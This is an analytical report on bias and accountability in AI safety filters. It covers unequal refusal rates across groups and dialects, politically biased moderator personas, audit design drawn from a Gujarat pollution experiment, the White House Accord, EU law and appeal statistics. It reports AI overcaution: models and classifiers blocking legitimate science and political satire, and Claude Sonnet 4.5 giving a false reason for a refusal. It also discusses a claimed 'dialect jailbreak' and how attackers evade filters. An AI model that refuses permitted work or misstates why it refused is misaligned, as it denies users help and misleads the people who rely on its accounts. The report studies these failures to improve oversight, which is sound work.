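State media in training data can explain only part of what the Oversight Board found. The Board asked all its questions in English, where Chinese or Thai state media should have less influence, and its main result was about refusals, not favourable answers. The models also behaved very differently, even though their developers draw on much of the same public web. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests about restrictive governments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59%. That difference more likely comes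 from what each company did after the initial training. The Board also suspects that later training produced the most consistent behaviour.

The Board's data can't show whether that training made a model too cautious by accident or on purpose. Researchers could learn more from open-weight models whose developers also publish the version from before refusal training. If that version criticises Xi as readily as Trump and the finished model doesn't, the later training caused the difference. Only the provider can make this comparison for a closed model.

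### Requests to insult a group

A model may protect some groups from abuse better than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for abusive text, then sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Refusal is the right response to such requests, so the groups with the fewest refusals were the least protected.

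GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom. Gemini and Llama refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

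One possible defense of this pattern is that abuse does more harm to people who already face a lot of it. A provider that believes this should write it into the rule. If the rule forbids demeaning anyone for their nationality, a model that will mock Canadians but not Mexicans applies it unequally.

Khorramrouz and Levy also tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and with it set to block only content very likely to be unsafe. The overall mix of responses hardly changed, which suggests that most of the protection came from the model's training. They ran each request only once. Their automatic labelling identified outright refusals well, but often confused full compliance with answers that complied and added a disclaimer.

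### Guardrails and the names of groups

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three safety classifiers, often called guardrails, and four filters that developers use to clean training data. They used sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about cisgender people and men.

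| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged. Among sentences that no data filter had flagged, the guardrails flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. Comparing only flagged sentences causes the same problem as relying on police records that list only the people officers stopped. The sentences about women may have been more sexual or abusive than those about men, which would justify some of the difference.

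Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. This is the most dramatic result but also the most doubtful, because a simple list of sexual words had flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, which suggests that many of them came from pornographic pages. A paired test that changed only the nationality would help show whether nationality itself affected the flagging.

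Two linguistics interns read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures are not false-positive rates, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked the interns whether to remove a document rather than whether a chatbot should produce it.

A business that installs a guardrail to protect against abuse could also get a political filter it didn't expect. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard flagged but no data filter did, it labeled 22.8% "politically sensitive." This count includes sentences that it rated only as controversial.

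### Dialect and the typo control

A filter may also react to how someone writes. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image requests from standard American English into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Slightly more than half were harmless. Three text filters then checked every version and made different kinds of error.

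- **NSFW-T**, an open-source classifier, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.
- **LatentGuard** caught 37.3% of the harmful requests in standard English and 52.4% in African American English, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1%.
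- **OpenAI's moderation service** almost never flagged a harmless request in any dialect. It caught 30.0% of the harmful ones in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

To test whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar spelling rather than dialect, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until each differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so its reaction to Chicano English had little to do with odd spelling.

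The effect of dialect is less clear for OpenAI's service. It caught 4.6 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests in Jamaican English, but typos alone, used as a control, lowered its detection rate by 2.8 points. More than half of the loss might therefore occur with any unusual spelling, and improving how the service handles misspelled text would also protect Jamaican speakers better.

Kim and colleagues traced the over-blocking to training data. When they trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for the other dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the average difference fell below 0.2 points. They doubt that developers can collect balanced data for every dialect, but their result suggests that a small amount could be enough. However,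 the same language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing. Real speakers vary much more, so a real filter would probably need more examples.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Users can reveal who they are by saying so or through their dialect, and a model may respond differently to each. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models the beginnings of about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some prompts stated that the user was a black, white or Singaporean man. Others left this out and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

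Of the two models, Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be black, but only 116 times when the instruction was in African American English and 16 times when it was in Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and argue that dialect gets past safeguards that react to explicit labels.

The evidence that dialect works as a jailbreak is weak. Gemma evaded the task 95 times when the instruction was in standard English and did not mention the user's identity, and slightly more often when it was in African American English. Stating the identity seems to have raised the number. Singaporean English did lower it below 95, but 97.8% of all failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than explicit refusals. The model may simply have been confused by receiving half a sentence.

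Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative about the people they described. In response to prompts about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., users who stated that they were black or Singaporean mostly got vague references to things like legal trouble, while those who wrote in dialect learned of his conviction. The blunter answer is more useful, so it is hard to count this as a loss of protection. The lower detection rates of OpenAI's moderation service are better evidence that dialect can weaken a safeguard.

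Other evidence suggests that stating a user's identity can make a model less helpful. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in a study that Haq and Saldías set out to extend. The models were less accurate and withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, weaker in English or from outside the United States.

### How a group can suffer both kinds of error

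A filter can block too many of a group's harmless requests and also miss more of its harmful ones. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. In standard English, harmless requests score 0.3 on average and harmful ones 0.7, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dialect might raise every score by 0.1, or it might make the scores less accurate and double their spread.

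| Texts | Harmless texts blocked | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Dialect, every score 0.1 higher | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Dialect, scores twice as spread out | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If every score for the group is too high, the group suffers more wrongful blocks but is better protected from harmful text. The provider can correct the scores by subtracting 0.1 if it can recognise the dialect. If the scores are less accurate, moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, so the provider needs a better classifier. Relying on particular words can cause this inaccuracy. An assessor who measured only false positives would find 15.9% in both cases and wouldn't know which remedy to recommend.

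NSFW-T's scores for African American English seem to have been too high in general, because it also caught 16.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety filters are both more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers. That is true of the three filters taken together, but no single filter made significantly more of both errors for the same dialect. A speaker of African American English would be wrongly blocked more often by a product that used NSFW-T, and less well protected by one that used OpenAI's service.

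### Moderators with a political persona

Many companies now use general-purpose language models to moderate text, and the instructions they give a model can bias it. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models answer a political questionnaire while playing invented personas. For each model, they then chose 400 personas with extreme views and had the model classify posts while playing each one.

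The personas hardly affected accuracy on general hate speech. Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. But on 688 posts that attacked political groups, all labelled hateful in the dataset, it was better at detecting attacks on its persona's own side.

| Target of the hateful posts | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
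| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Qwen2.5-32B showed the same partisan pattern. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't, and its left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group. This may mean larger models follow an assigned persona more closely, though three models are too few to be sure.

Anyone who can edit a moderator's instructions could therefore favour one party without changing the moderator's overall accuracy much. The experiment deliberately used extreme personas and did not test a commercial moderation system, so it shows that this bias is possible but does not establish whether companies introduce it. An assessor should read the moderator's instructions and measure its error rates separately for attacks on each political side.

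### Newer models and untested filters

The Oversight Board's study includes much newer models than most of the other audits. It covers successors to all three models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested, but the Board asked them about governments, not about abuse of religious or ethnic groups, so the results don't show whether newer models still protect Mexicans better than Canadians. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the Board had finished its queries, and the refusal rates it measured may not apply to them.

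None of these audits examined the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use for biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifier blocked a lot of legitimate science, and it would be useful to know whether it blocked more when the scientist wrote in Indian English or Portuguese. The Board's study also did not cover consumer apps, requests in other languages, or any effect of the user's location or account history. The flyer and limerick test takes only 400 requests per model, so a provider could run it before every release.

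## Disclosure and independent audits

Anyone with an account can test whether a model will mock a king, but people outside the company can learn that a filtering threshold changed, or who requested the change, only if the provider publishes that information or gives an auditor access to it.

### What outsiders need to see

Each kind of abuse leaves traces in different records.

| What to publish | What it could expose |
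|---|---|
| Category definitions, with examples from near the boundary | A rule that fits somebody's business interest better than the stated danger |
| A dated log of rule and threshold changes, with who asked and who approved | Capture, unauthorised changes |
| Flag rates and error rates by language, dialect and viewpoint | Discriminatory enforcement |
| Exemptions granted and refused, by type and country of applicant | Favouritism towards large customers |
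| Government requests, including informal ones, and the response | Political pressure |

These records are much more useful together. For example, part of the fall in cybersecurity flags with Claude Fable 5.1 came from a looser rule, but a reader with only the rates would have mistaken this for better accuracy. The column for who asked may be the most valuable in the table, because most accusations of capture lack evidence of intent. It is also the easiest to falsify, since a favour can begin with an unrecorded phone call.

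Providers need to report sample sizes alongside error rates. If reviewers find three wrong flags among 1,000 legitimate requests in Danish, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. If a provider published only "0.3%", readers could mistake a serious disparity for noise, or noise for a serious disparity.

### What providers publish now

Every leading provider publishes some of this.

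| Provider | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filtered categories, app instructions, some overall flag rates, conditions for exemptions | The classifiers' full rules, error rates by language, number of exemptions refused |
| OpenAI | A long specification of how its models should behave, a description of its classifiers, outside test results on biology | Error rates in ordinary use, or by group |
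| Google | The categories and settings of the filter that developers can adjust | Error rates, the Gemini app's instructions |
| xAI | Grok's system instructions, with their history | Classifier rules, error rates |
| Meta | Llama models and the Llama Guard classifier, for anyone to download and test | How it filters its own apps |
| DeepSeek | Models for anyone to download and test | What its app blocks, and on whose instructions |

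None of the six appears to publish false-positive rates by language from real traffic, or a log of who requested each change to its filter. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025, and Anthropic released the code for its paired requests. Those tests mainly concerned American politics, and each company evaluated its own models.

AI companies also publish little about government demands to change what their models will write. Their reports on government requests mostly cover demands for users' data. Google has for years published governments' demands to remove material from services such as Search and YouTube, so it is clearly able to track demands of this kind.

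The Oversight Board addressed this gap in its July 2026 report on political speech, with five recommendations to AI companies:

1. Disclose government requests that affect a model's output, and explain the response, at every stage from training to regular checks after release.
2. Publish a policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law.
3. Tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and name the restriction and the jurisdiction.
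4. Look for restrictive speech laws that a model has picked up by accident, then report and correct the problem.
5. Give businesses and governments that build on a model standard documents about its safety measures.

Providers do best on the fifth of these standards, since most publish system or model cards. The third is harder to meet than it looks. A provider can explain a classifier's block because it knows which category the classifier flagged, but it often doesn't know why a trained model refused, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. To be honest in its notice, the provider would sometimes have to say that it doesn't know the reason.

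The Board's list is aimed at governments and would do less to expose a provider serving itself or a large customer. It doesn't include a log of threshold changes or a count of exemptions. *An Export We Don't Want*, a summary of the study by Board member Suzor, also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts, which could cover both.

### Whether disclosure helps people evade the filter

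Providers' main objection to disclosure is that detail helps attackers, and for some details this is clearly right. If a provider published exactly which steps in making a pathogen its classifier flags, an attacker would learn which steps to disguise, and perhaps which steps matter. A table of missed harmful requests by language would also show attackers which language the filter handles worst.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers evade filters justifies much less secrecy than providers maintain. Attackers can already learn a good deal by sending requests and seeing what gets through. Publishing false-positive rates and counts of exemptions or government requests would give them little help. The objection barely applies to political satire, where evading a filter does not give anyone a weapon.

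Three compromises are available, and they differ in which hidden changes they would catch.

Publishing the rules but not the thresholds would reveal a new category, such as Anthropic's concealed limit on AI development work. It would not reveal a change like Meta's in October 2023, when the company reportedly lowered the threshold for hiding comments from the Palestinian territories without changing the written rule.

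Providers could publish everything about their filters after a delay, since an old threshold is of little use to an attacker once the classifier has been replaced. But the limit on AI development work was secret for only a short time, and a delay would have kept it hidden for all of that time. Learning the reason after an election also doesn't help a voter whose request for a protest flyer was refused.

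A provider could make delayed publication harder to fake with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Every day it would publish the hash of a file containing its rules and thresholds, and months later it would publish the file itself. Anyone could then recompute the hash, which would not match if someone had altered the file. A match proves that the file has not changed since its hash was published, but not that the filter was using those rules and thresholds.

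An auditor with confidential access to the live settings could catch all these changes, including a threshold tightened for one political view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends confidential access on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The second reason is weaker, since a company may call almost anything commercially sensitive. Confidentiality can also defeat the purpose of an audit. An auditor who knew about the secret limit on Fable 5 but could not mention it would have been no help to the researchers it affected.

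The compromises work best in combination. The provider could publish its rules immediately, announce each threshold change as "stricter" or "looser", and release the exact thresholds when it retires the classifier. The auditor would see everything immediately and have the right to announce that an undisclosed change had occurred, without giving details that would help an attacker. Only testing can find a bias that the model picked up in training, because no rule or setting records it.

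### How audits are captured

Auditors are enforcers too, and they can be captured in the same way. The company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again. Future fees are a legal reward for leniency, so no bribe is necessary.

An auditor can also mislead customers without lying. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests honestly within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then read as approval of the whole system. The same firm might have helped design the controls it is judging. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, warns that firms that don't do the work properly can undercut those that do. Both writers' firms sell audits and would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out, so this is also a case of bootleggers and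 Baptists. They still seem to be right, and there is unusually good evidence from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

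Hardly anyone believed the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which they randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

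1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

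Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, which let them compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
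| Soot and dust readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. The auditors had apparently chosen figures that passed without looking too good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the 39% in the table suggests that auditors still made up some figures.

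Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The difference therefore came from the changed incentive, rather than from better auditors signing up for the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest fall relative to how much plants differ. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The fall came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the sample.

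The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the experiment didn't randomise when it started. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee won't cover the cost of the measurements.

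### Terms for a filter audit

The experiment concerned chimneys and drains in one Indian state, so its numbers won't apply to AI companies, but the incentives are similar enough that a filter audit could borrow the experiment's design.

- **Assignment.** A body that no provider controls draws the auditor from a list of qualified firms, for a fixed term that the provider can't cut short. Few firms can assess a biology classifier, so the draw may have to be separate for each subject.
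- **Payment.** Providers pay into a common fund, which pays a flat fee that covers the work. To detect a false-positive rate of 1% in one language against 0.5% in another, an auditor needs about 4,700 legitimate requests in each. With 20 languages and two reviewers per request, that makes 188,000 judgements. At a minute each and $40 an hour, the labelling alone costs about $125,000, so a $50,000 audit that claims to have done it probably hasn't.
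- **Back-checks.** A second team repeats a random 20% of the auditor's tests and judgements. An auditor who falsifies five results then has about a 67% chance that the team will check at least one of them, and with ten the chance is 89%.
- **Accuracy pay.** The auditor earns more for matching the back-checks, whether the result flatters the provider or not. Honest reviewers will disagree about satire more than laboratories disagree about soot, so in contested categories the comparison should be with a politically mixed panel.
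- **Real records.** In Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to switch on their pollution controls. A filter auditor should sample stored logs from dates that the provider didn't choose, then run the same requests through the live system.
- **Scope.** The contract names false positives and unequal enforcement as well as missed dangers.
- **Consequences.** The auditor publishes its main findings, and someone with the power to penalise the provider receives the rest.

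Back-checks should be easier with filters than with factories because a second team can read exactly the same requests, whereas a factory's wastewater changes between visits.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

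In early December the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start a month before there are any standards for them to check.

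The Accord compares poorly with the Gujarat terms. The company hires the auditor, which in practice means choosing and paying it. Desai notes that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. The Accord also doesn't provide for back-checks, and the auditor sends its reports to a committee of the company's own board.

The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they shouldn't as risks, but it doesn't name unequal enforcement. An auditor could truthfully certify that a filter blocks help with nerve agents without noticing that it also blocks poems about Xi Jinping. If auditors count only the harmful requests that get through, a company can improve its result by blocking more of everything, which will hurt users whose requests are wrongly blocked.

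Some companies are going further than the Accord requires. Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations in the past, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to invite.

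Another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. That seems to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find. These are good conditions, but they leave the company free to pick a different evaluator next year, and a flat fee alone would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat.

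Evaluators' own interests also shape what they look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, is about the risk that AI models covertly work against their developers. Its method of trying to verify or refute a developer's safety claim would suit filters well. A provider could claim that false-positive rates in its 20 largest languages differ by no more than half a percentage point, and an auditor could test that. No provider has made such a claim so far.

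Choosing evaluators is already politically contentious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Such suspicions would matter even more in an audit of political bias, and choosing auditors at random from a varied list would address them better than any one firm's assurances.

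A standards body could run the draw. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test models before release, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is funded by fees from the American brokers it regulates, but a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar supervisor, an AI body could become a central pool that the largest companies control together. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns in general terms that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

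### Audits under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act has the strongest audit rules now in force for content filtering. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The audits cover unequal enforcement because the Act requires companies to apply their content rules objectively and with regard to users' fundamental rights.

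The company still chooses the auditor, though, and Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit on how many years an auditor could serve the same company, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The Act was also written for services that host or find other people's content, so its application to a chatbot's own answers is uncertain. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the 45 million threshold for the Act's rules on the largest services, and the European Commission was considering whether to bring it under those rules.

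The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Its voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, but the developers choose the evaluators. The four risks the code singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest existing equivalent to the Gujarat design, since the company would have no say in who evaluated its model.

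| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Is unequal enforcement in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Not among the named risks |
| Digital Services Act | The company | The company | Yes, where the Act applies |
| AI Act code of practice | The company | The company | Not among the four main risks |
| Commission's own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | Possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights |

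The six companies could close part of this gap without waiting for a law. They are writing their auditors' contracts this month, and the Accord does not prohibit them from adding a measurement of false positives by language, a paired test on political subjects, and a right to publish the results.

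## Notice and appeals

An appeal can get one person's wrongly blocked request answered, and if the provider learns from it, other people benefit too. An audit can show that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests in Danish, but it doesn't get any of those requests answered.

### The steps of an appeal

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot which common drugs are most dangerous in combination, and a classifier blocks the answer. A working appeal has six steps:

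1. **Notice.** The pharmacist learns that a filter blocked the answer.
2. **A true reason.** The provider names the rule it applied, and says whether a classifier, a trained refusal or a person applied it.
3. **A new reviewer.** Someone who didn't make the first decision, and who knows enough pharmacology, reads the request.
4. **A deadline.** The decision arrives while the answer is still useful.
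5. **A remedy.** The pharmacist gets the answer, and the provider removes the flag from the account's record.
6. **Correction.** The provider finds out why the classifier went wrong and fixes it, so that it doesn't block the next pharmacist.

Users can't appeal a silent fallback because they don't know it happened, as with Anthropic's hidden limit on frontier AI development. The same can happen in an app that another company has built on the model, if that company sets up a fallback without telling its customers.

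An invented reason can prevent an appeal just as effectively. A user who believed Claude Sonnet 4.5's false claim that it refuses flyers about any political figure would probably have given up, because a rule that applies to everyone sounds fair. The notice should therefore come from the provider's logs, not from the model. If the logs show that no classifier fired, a reviewer can learn more by resending the request with another politician's name than by reading the model's explanation.

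The leading providers' appeal procedures mostly cover bans. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, lets members of a suspended organisation request a review, and accepts complaints about warnings by email. It warns that replies are slower than usual and sets no deadline. Its appeals page offers no way to contest a single blocked answer.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) commits the company to even less. OpenAI "may" tell users why it acted against them and "may" reassess the decision if they appeal, though it promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI wrote that a person reviews appeals against account terminations. Neither company promises a reviewer who had no part in the first decision.

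### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. It reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous half-year. The table also includes its figures for early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Share of bans appealed | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
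|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the latest period, users appealed about as often as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have become more lenient on appeal, or started banning a kind of account that is harder to judge. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

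They also don't show how many bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would be mistakes. The known minimum is the 42,000 that Anthropic overturned, assuming it overturned them because they were wrong. The truth depends on who didn't appeal, and two invented cases show how much this matters:

- Suppose 10 million of the bans hit fake accounts that someone had created in bulk, all correctly banned and none appealed. If the remaining 1.4 million bans were wrong 10.6% of the time, there would be about 148,000 mistakes.
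- Suppose only one wrongly banned user in 50 appealed, and all of them won. There would be 2.1 million mistakes.

Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of 2,000 bans that nobody appealed. Reviewers would find about 210 mistakes if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and none if Anthropic had already overturned every wrong ban. At 15 minutes per ban, the review would take only 500 hours.

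The 10.6% success rate is uncertain. Anthropic was slow to reply, so some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided at the end of June. If it had decided only 300,000, the success rate would be 14%. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

None of these numbers measures how often the filter blocks a legitimate answer. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service, which can include fraud, and for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, so someone can lose their account without ever having an answer blocked. Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by reason, country or language, so they can't show whether enforcement is discriminatory.

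For the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI reports on complaints from EU users in separate data files.

### How appeals work under the Digital Services Act

The Act gives social media users in the EU a right to most of the six steps. A service that hosts users' content must send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the service's rules. The statement must give the facts and the rule, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to contest the decision. Platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's public database.

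All but the smallest online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. A user who is unhappy with the result can go to an independent out-of-court body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the user can still sue.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. AI filters also mostly enforce the provider's own rules, so a right to appeal that covered only illegal content would do little for their users.

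| Who reviewed the decision | Decisions appealed or reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (bans, first half of 2026) | 398,000 | 10.6% |
| Platforms' own complaint systems in the EU | 165 million | 30% |
| Tumblr (EU users, first half of 2025) | 7,656 | 43% |
| Out-of-court bodies (first half of 2025) | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all content it could see | about 2,900 | 59% |
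| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts only | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Tumblr row comes from Automattic's *Report Appeals*. It includes duplicate appeals, and without them the rate would be 52%. The large differences between the rows don't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes than the platforms. Many of the appeals Anthropic receives may come from fraudsters with nothing to lose by trying, and Anthropic reviews its own decisions. Users also choose which decisions to appeal, so a reversal rate doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions.

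### What happened at Appeals Centre Europe

The last two rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. The Centre is an out-of-court body, free for users, that handles disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The 59% rate covers complaints about both removals and harmful posts that platforms had left up. For removals alone, which more closely resemble blocked AI answers, the rate was 52%.

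In most cases the Centre never saw the disputed content. It asks the platform for the post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. It did this in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. Counting these default decisions as reversals would give a reversal rate of 88%, which reflects the platforms' failure to cooperate more than their mistakes.

Users with suspended accounts fared worst. The Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre reports that many users who won by default were frustrated, understandably, since the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

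A decision took 65 days on average. Platforms sometimes comply, but they don't consistently tell the Centre whether they have. In one case, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre decided for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March.

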